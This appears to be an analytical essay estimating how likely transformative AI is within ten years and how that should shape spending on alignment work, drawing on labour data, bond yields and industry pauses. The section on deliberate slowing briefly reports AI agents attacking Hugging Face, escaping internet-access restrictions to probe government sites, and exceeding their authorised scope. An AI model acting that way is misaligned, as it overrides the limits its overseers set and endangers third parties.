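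Large companies are further ahead in adopting AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms often pay for reorganisation and training well before they benefit, so the unchanged share is only weak evidence against a later boom, though it is stronger evidence that the boom has not yet begun.

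If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, employment should fall in the jobs it does best. The best evidence comes from the "Canaries" study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which follows American employment by age and occupation. Its August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers, but that workers in general are not yet being displaced on a large scale.

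Remote work could explain some of the gap. Most of the exposed jobs can be done remotely, which makes it harder to train beginners and easier to hire people abroad instead. The first version of the study, from 2025, still found the pattern after leaving out occupations suited to remote work, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. For a high p to be reasonable, the gap would need to spread to experienced workers and show up in wages.

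More activity doesn't necessarily mean more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). This would happen if coding were about 36% of the work of producing a release and AI left the rest unchanged. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56% (own calculations). The lack of a corresponding rise in downloads counts more strongly against a high near-term probability of transformative AI, because it suggests that users did not want much of the extra software.

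### What interest rates imply

Investors have a financial reason to notice if transformative AI is coming soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected this, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher than they are. The argument applies whether they expect the AI to be wonderful or deadly.

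People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today. People who expect to be dead have even less. In both cases, fewer people lend and more want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate. The standard formula is

real interest rate = ρ + σg

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including their risk of death, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how much they want to keep their consumption even over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone knew that growth was about to jump to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

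In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish illustrate the effect of extinction risk with a loan. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year. If you borrow $10 at no interest, you will repay only $5 on average, so you should borrow as much as you can. You would be indifferent to borrowing only if the interest rate were 100%.

There is some direct evidence that people behave this way. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how extinction risk affects interest rates, so the step from individuals to the whole economy rests on theory. The evidence linking growth to interest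 rates is better. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth.

The forum post also calculates how much 30-year real rates should rise for different timelines. Its model assumes growth of 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, then a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth.

| Probability of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
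|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The predicted interest rate depends little on how dangerous the AI is. Under the 45% forecast, it rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% as the chance of extinction goes from 0% to 100%. Interest rates are therefore evidence about p but hardly any about r.

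For a ten-year bond, the same assumptions give a rise of 0.8 points if p is 10%, 2.2 points if p is 26% and 3.7 points if p is 40% (own calculations). At the end of 2022, the real rate on both ten-year and 30-year American government bonds was 1.6%. The model predicts 2.8% even without AI, which is too high, but Chow and colleagues thought the comparison still ruled out a high chance of transformative AI within ten years.

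Rates have risen considerably since then. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a March interview from the Mercatus Center, Halperin gave the 30-year real rate as 2.75%. He said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below what it would be if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe. By 23 November it was 3.19%, and the ten-year rate was 2.78%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German article on American bonds.

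The ten-year rate has therefore risen about 1.2 points since the end of 2022. If AI were the only reason, p would be about 15% in the model (own calculation), but there are many other reasons. *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article from the week before, attributes most of the latest rise to expectations that the Federal Reserve will raise its own rates. The American government also has to borrow about $1.9 trillion this year, while AI companies compete for the same lenders. A column in early October, *Can Wall Street keep partying while bond markets burn?* (2026), interprets the rise mainly as a sign of strong expected growth, but notes that the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds had reached a 12-year high.

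Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge* reports that the bank ING tried to separate these causes. ING attributes about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to hopes of faster growth. The ten-year real rate rose by about one percentage point over the past year, so growth hopes would account for about 0.14 points, which corresponds to a p of about 2% in the model (own calculations). Even this may be too high, since investors who expect AI to raise growth from 2% to 3% would push up rates without expecting anything transformative.

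### How much to trust the bond market

The model represents everyone as one person who shares in the gains. If only a small elite gets rich, everyone else may keep saving and interest rates may hardly move. Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices depend mostly on wealthy investors, and that 30% growth could not happen without benefiting most of the economy. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that unequal gains could strengthen the argument. If people who are wealthy when transformative AI arrives control more of the AI labour, everyone has a reason to accumulate wealth beforehand, and savers demand a higher return before they will lend. In his main scenarios, one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16%. If he is right, today's rates are even harder to reconcile with a high p.

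Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can mean either more of what people already buy or new things that nobody can buy today. Someone who expects to own five cars in 2040 has little reason to save for a sixth, but someone who expects a treatment in 2040 that adds 20 healthy years has an excellent reason to save for it, and that saving would lower interest rates. Uncertainty has a similar effect, because people who think AI might take their jobs may save more as a precaution, even if they expect the economy as a whole to boom.

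Investors may also be wrong. Chow and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that anyone who recognized the mistake could make a lot of money. They estimated that a rise of three percentage points in long-term rates would shift about $1 trillion in the market for American government bonds alone. Professional investors are unlikely to overlook a gain that large. However, a bet on rising rates pays only if they rise while the investor is still alive to collect, which a sudden catastrophe would prevent. Betting against long-term bonds for years is also risky, because an investor who is right about AI could still lose money if a recession pushes rates down first.

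A donor who thinks investors are underestimating AI can also borrow at today's rates and spend the money on safety work now. Unlike the bet, this works even if nobody else changes their mind. It also reverses Hanson's case for saving, at least for donors whose p is much higher than bond prices imply.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested whether bond investors react to AI by looking at yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. If good news about AI makes transformative AI seem closer, the theory of Chow and colleagues implies that yields should rise. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were larger after releases that made forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI sooner.

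A standard model implies that the average AI release lowered investors' yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either disaster or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds up the effects of the releases in 2023 and 2024 and finds that the yearly probability fell by three percentage points in total. This is hard to believe, because investors would have had to start with a probability of at least 3% a year, or about 26% over ten years (own calculation), and then lower it each time AI improved.

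Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations for lower yields. AI may shift income to wealthy people who save more, or raise expected tax revenue and so make government debt safer. Björkegren added models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases but rose by about as much around open ones, so the combined effect was roughly zero. Since the technology is much the same in both, investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about how capable it is. The release dates may also coincide with unrelated news.

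These tests make interest rates less useful as a measure of p. If yields fall when AI improves, a low rate is not clear evidence that investors expect little from AI. The level of rates is still decent evidence against a p of 40% or more, because smaller influences would probably not obscure the predicted rise of nearly four points. But we can't use it to distinguish a p of 2% from a p of 15%, and many of the thresholds for alignment work fall in that range.

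### Why adoption may take decades

Investors can expect little from AI within ten years without thinking that it will stop improving. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Methods may improve quickly, but products have to be shown to work in real use, and adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations can change. They therefore expect AI's effects to unfold over decades.

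Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rearranged the whole factory around many small motors, retrained workers and changed their management practices. These changes took nearly 40 years.

Progress is slower still where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool meant to predict sepsis in hospital patients. It did well in the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes "predicted" what the doctor already knew. No increase in general intelligence would have revealed this without a time-consuming trial on real patients.

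Alexander replies that electricity could not install itself. A company that buys computers needs an IT department, security experts and specialist software. A sufficiently capable AI could do all of this work, plan its own introduction and train the staff who will use it. He starts with the roughly 20 years that personal computers took to spread through most jobs and halves that figure for AI, partly because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' revenue did at the same stage.

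This is a good answer to the problem of expertise, but AI would still need licences, and it can't make a five-year medical trial finish in a week. Alexander agrees that regulation is the best argument for a long delay, but notes that it has delayed Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years. He expects AI to be used first in jobs that need no government approval, and its record there to help it get approved elsewhere. If he is right, adoption would be uneven, with software and advertising changing in a few years while hospitals and courts took decades.

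Slow adoption also offers less protection from catastrophe than from unemployment. Alexander's median estimate is four years from AGI to AI smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields, and ten years for the diffusion gap. He therefore expects superhuman AI to exist before ordinary companies finish adopting its predecessors. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people can keep AI from controlling anything important, but whether that happens depends on what people choose to do.

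### Competition and deliberate slowing

A high p requires AI companies to continue their work as it gets more dangerous and disruptive, but in 2026 some of them paused parts of it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments.

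OpenAI went further in September and paused training of its latest models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI dropped a model release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

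Pauses this short hardly change p. If the chance of transformative AI is a constant 3% a year, p for ten years is 26%, and a two-month halt across the whole industry lowers it by less than half a percentage point. A two-year halt would lower it to 22% (own calculations). The pauses matter more as evidence that a company will give up some of its lead when it is alarmed by its own AI. If the pauses become more frequent as AI becomes more capable, forecasts that assume no slowdown predict transformative AI too early.

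In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more organised slowdown. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

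A single company's refusal can be enough to undo an agreement to pause. If five leading companies each had an independent 80% chance of keeping to the pause, the chance that all five would do so would be only 33% (own calculation). In practice, their decisions would be linked, because each would watch the others, and one defection would give the rest an excuse to do the same.

A government could force all the AI companies to stop, but the American government has said it will not. In *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), the Associated Press reports that the president also rejected "putting on brakes". On the same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU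 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These decisions make a high p somewhat more reasonable, since regulation is the main thing that could hold back capable AI.

Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing down. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but neither agreement is close to a pause. Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks would produce a well-designed pause even if the United States wanted one today. He thinks China has a reason to agree, because it is behind and would gain time, but China experts in Washington gave a less hopeful account of its record in negotiations.

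The public could change these calculations quickly. Alexander puts the chance of a "warning shot" at 50%. This is an AI disaster or near-disaster that happens before AI becomes too powerful to stop and frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the start of the Covid pandemic. Mass unemployment might have a similar effect. Very high estimates of p are harder to justify because the faster AI transforms the economy, the more people it harms or frightens, and the more likely they are to demand that somebody stop it. A forecast should include a real chance of political delay even if no government favours one now.

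### Hanson's list, seven years later

In 2019, AI Impacts asked Hanson what evidence would change his views. His answers were fairly specific, so they are useful for checking how much the world has changed since then.

| What Hanson wanted to see | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Job automation leaving its past trend | Young workers in exposed jobs have lost ground, but this is a different measure | Untested |
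| AI having much effect on business practice | Wide use in large firms, little effect on profit | Partly met |
| Advances that are unusually large compared with earlier ones | Faster progress on several indexes since 2024, mostly in many steps | Partly met |
| Experienced researchers who judge AI to be close, problem by problem | Many now expect it soon, but they disagree about what is missing | Partly met |
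| One design performing 10 or 100 times better than another for the same effort | Better memory raised one model's ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%, but on a single test | Untested in general |
| A major difference in design between human and other primate brains | AI progress can't settle this | Untested |

Hanson has the best data on the first item. The American government's O*NET database divides work into about 800 occupations, and over 20 years people rated how automated each one was on a scale from one to five. Hanson found that 25 mundane characteristics of a job predicted half of the variation in these ratings, and that this had hardly changed in two decades. Increases in a job's automation had almost no effect on its wages or on the number of people doing it.

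A break in either pattern would be strong evidence against Hanson's view that AI is just another stage of ordinary automation. If the ability to describe a job in words suddenly predicted automation better than his 25 characteristics, language models would be the likely cause. The Canaries study suggests the second pattern may be starting to break, at least for young workers. But Hanson's result was about whole occupations, and a firm that hires fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff might barely change an occupation's total employment.

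The list is less useful as an early warning. Hanson himself said that the automation data track AI's actual effects, not the small chance of an extreme outcome, and that a change in them would show it was time to prepare for labour-market upheaval, not that people should have started early. The ratings are also updated irregularly, so a sharp change in 2026 could take years to appear. A donor who waits for O*NET ratings to change before funding alignment research would rely on one of the slowest indicators available. Monthly payroll records like those in the Canaries study would give an earlier signal, especially if the losses began to reach workers in their thirties and forties.

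## Three worked decisions

People choosing a career or a budget now have to use the probabilities they have, because they can't wait for payroll records to show how soon transformative AI will arrive. The table shows the calculation for three views and a variation on the first. The inputs are illustrations, not estimates by named people. The break-even figures use Jones's condition, first as he published it and then with all ten years of spending included (own calculations).

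| View | p | r | Break-even p, as published | Break-even p, ten years of cost | What the view supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and smooth | 5% | 1% | 33% | never | A watch group |
| Middling | 20% | 5% | 6.7% | 67% | Worthwhile as published, but timing decides |
| Soon | 60% | 10% | 3.3% | 33% | Worthwhile, and most of it now |
| Late but dangerous | 5% | 50% | 0.67% | 6.7% | Worthwhile as published, starting with work that lasts |

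Experts give risks of roughly this size. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. These figures are not quite r, because they allow for further safety work and include disasters that most people would survive.

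### What each view supports

Someone who expects slow, smooth progress should reject a large programme, since their p of 5% is far below the 33% it requires. A small group can still be worthwhile. In the researcher-year example, where each doubling of the field's total work removes 5% of the risk, another year of work is worthwhile at this p until the field has done about 2,900 researcher-years (own calculation). A group of a hundred, which is close to Hanson's idea of a watch group, would take 29 years to do that much. On the same figures, today's field of over a thousand people is too big.

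The middling view easily passes the published break-even test, so the decision depends on timing. A p of 20% is right at the timing threshold for work that is ten times as valuable if AI arrives early, but far below the 71% threshold for work without that advantage. A donor with this view could fund neglected work that would matter most in an early arrival now, and save the money for other work. Work that lasts can also be worth doing now, even if it is no more valuable in an early arrival. If saved money will be worth 3 units later, such work must still be worth at least 2.75 then (own calculation).

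Someone who expects AI soon, with p at 60%, can be much more pessimistic about what the money achieves. If spending can remove only a fifth as much risk, the break-even probability is still only 16.7%. The work fails to break even only if spending removes that little risk and also has to cover ten years of cost. But 60% is below the strictest timing threshold of 71%, so even this person has a reason to postpone some work, such as routine fixes for well-measured faults that AI may soon make cheaply.

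Someone who doubts that transformative AI will arrive soon can also support the work. If p stays at 5% but r is 50%, the published break-even probability is only 0.67%. Some people think the danger is that high. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a public event at Harvard estimated beforehand, on average, a 50.5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, though people who attend such events are hardly typical. A national programme, however, narrowly fails the break-even test if it has to cover ten years of costs. Because 5% is below both timing thresholds, this sceptic should mostly fund work that lasts, such as training researchers.

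### What would reverse each answer

The next table varies one input at a time and shows the value at which each answer changes (own calculations). The first two rows use Jones's published condition. In the last row, m is the value of today's work if AI arrives early. If AI arrives late, today's work is worth 0.5 and saved money is worth 3.

| Input | Slow and smooth | Middling | Soon | Late but dangerous |
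|---|---|---|---|---|
| r at the break-even point | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Effectiveness at the break-even point, relative to Jones's baseline | 6.7 times | 0.33 times | 0.06 times | 0.13 times |
| m above which working now beats waiting | 48 | 10 | 1.7 | 48 |

On the slow view, r is the input to watch because it only has to reach 6.7%, while p would have to reach 33%. The most relevant observation would be AI that keeps escaping ordinary safeguards after companies have tried to fix it. An impressive new system should raise p only if it is impressive given the resources used to build it. Hanson told AI Impacts about an analysis in which AlphaGo was ahead of the trend by date, but not after the analyst accounted for computing power.

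For the middling view, the decision depends on m. It falls as more people join the field, so waiting looks better if funding keeps growing and funders run out of good proposals. Faster AI progress would favor starting now. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028. Suppose AI does so in 2027, and suppose that result is twice as likely if transformative AI is less than ten years away than if it is further off. Then p should rise from 20% to 33%, and an m of 5 would be enough to justify starting now (own calculation). Experts' record of underestimating AI on tests is already a small reason to raise p.

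The answer for someone who expects AI soon could change if savings kept their value even if AI arrived early. With m at 10, waiting becomes better once saved money would be worth more than 8.3 in that case (own calculation). That would require AI systems that can do research cheaply and be trusted before the danger comes. Evidence of this would be AI solving alignment problems that have no ready-made test, in a way outsiders can check.

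For the late but dangerous view, the answer changes if r falls below 6.7%. Evidence that alignment methods keep working as models become much more capable would lower r.

In Jones's model, the date of the danger matters less than these inputs. Optimal spending is 16.9% of GDP if the danger is five years away, 15.8% if it is ten and 10.2% if it is twenty. The size of the risk matters more than the date. When Jones raised the maximum risk in his simulations from 2% to 10%, the share of runs in which optimal spending was zero fell from 33.1% to 12.8%.

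### A researcher, a foundation and a government

A researcher can't save a year of work for later, so the alternative to alignment work is another job, or training that makes later work better. By the figures in the researcher-year example, alignment work is worthwhile on every view except the slow one. But that example compares it with saving about 100 lives a year. Few jobs do that much good, so for most researchers alignment work is worthwhile at a lower p.

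Deciding whether to train first is harder. Suppose a five-year doctorate is useless if AI arrives before the student finishes. At a constant hazard rate, the doctorate keeps 97% of its expected value if p is 5%, 89% if p is 20% and 63% if p is 60% (own calculations). The last figure is probably too high, because people who expect AI soon usually put much of the probability in the next few years. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He had enough time, and he now considers the book one of the best things he has done. This is only one favourable case, but it is consistent with the calculations for a moderate p. Forethought's advice to concentrate on early dates suits people who can already do the work.

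A foundation can spread its money over several views, and it should multiply p by r within each view before averaging. If it gives equal weight to the three main views, the average risk is 2.35%. Multiplying the average p by the average r gives only 1.5%, which is too low because the people who expect AI soonest also think it most dangerous (own calculations).

A foundation that saves must also choose what to hold. Forethought notes that shares in the leading AI companies are most valuable if transformative AI arrives soon, but a foundation would then have the least time to spend the gains. If it arrives late, a crash may erase the gains before then. A foundation that saves for a late arrival should therefore hold other assets.

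A government has to justify its spending to people who may care little about the far future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that the longtermist case goes too far for a democracy, because it would require reducing the risk even if that placed extreme burdens on people alive today.

With American lives valued at $10 million each, a billion-dollar programme is worth its cost on the middling view if it removes about 0.003% of the risk. It must remove 0.06% on the slow view and 0.0005% on the view that AI will come soon (own calculations). Jones's baseline figure of about 0.001% is enough only on the last view, while the 2.4% from the researcher-year example is enough on all three. A government with any of these views therefore has good reason to start with small test programmes.

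Governments can also change p directly by restricting AI. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market. A government should use a lower p when it calculates its research budget if it expects to delay dangerous AI, but not if it is merely willing to.

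### Common mistakes

The event being forecast can easily change partway through the calculation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for full automation differed by more than 69 years depending on which of two descriptions they were given. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared several forecasters under one definition of AGI and admits that the definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely. The comparison can still show whether each forecaster's date moved, but it is less reliable for showing who expects AGI earliest.

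Sources can also differ in what they mean by "catastrophe". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for several, including weapons and cyberattacks, even with pragmatic safeguards. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth 34,000 times as much (own calculation), so that 10% is not a suitable value for r in a calculation about extinction. Readers can spot this mistake by checking whether an argument takes its probability from one source and its damage from another.

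A risk estimate comes out too low if it counts the probability of dangerous AI twice. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade. That figure already includes the chance that dangerous AI arrives, so multiplying it by a p of 20% would wrongly reduce it to 2%. AI Impacts likewise asks survey respondents about extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances, without assuming that any particular AI arrives. Portfolio reports that the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest round.

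This mistake can reverse a decision. Jones's 1% is the risk for the whole decade, the same as in the middling view, where 20% times 5% is 1%. Someone who multiplies Jones's 1% by 20% again gets 0.2%, which is below the published break-even risk of 0.33%, and wrongly concludes that the best amount to spend is zero. Only an estimate that begins with "if such AI arrives" needs to be multiplied by p.

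A median date can't replace p. Of two people whose median is 2050, one who expects a constant hazard rate has a p of 25% for the next ten years, while one who expects ten equal stages and thinks the first has just begun has a p of just under 1% (own calculations). Ord thinks almost everyone would interpret a median of four years as "between 3 and 5 years", even from a forecaster whose range runs to decades. Planners make this mistake when they treat the years before the median date as safe, and critics make it when they declare the forecast wrong the year after.

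Passing the break-even test also doesn't settle when to start. A donor with the middling view might see that their 20% probability is above the 6.7% threshold and spend everything at once. If the work is no more valuable in an early arrival (m = 1), spending now has an expected value of 0.6 units, a quarter of the 2.4 units the money would be worth if saved (own calculation). A sign of this mistake is an argument for starting at once that doesn't estimate what the same money could do later.
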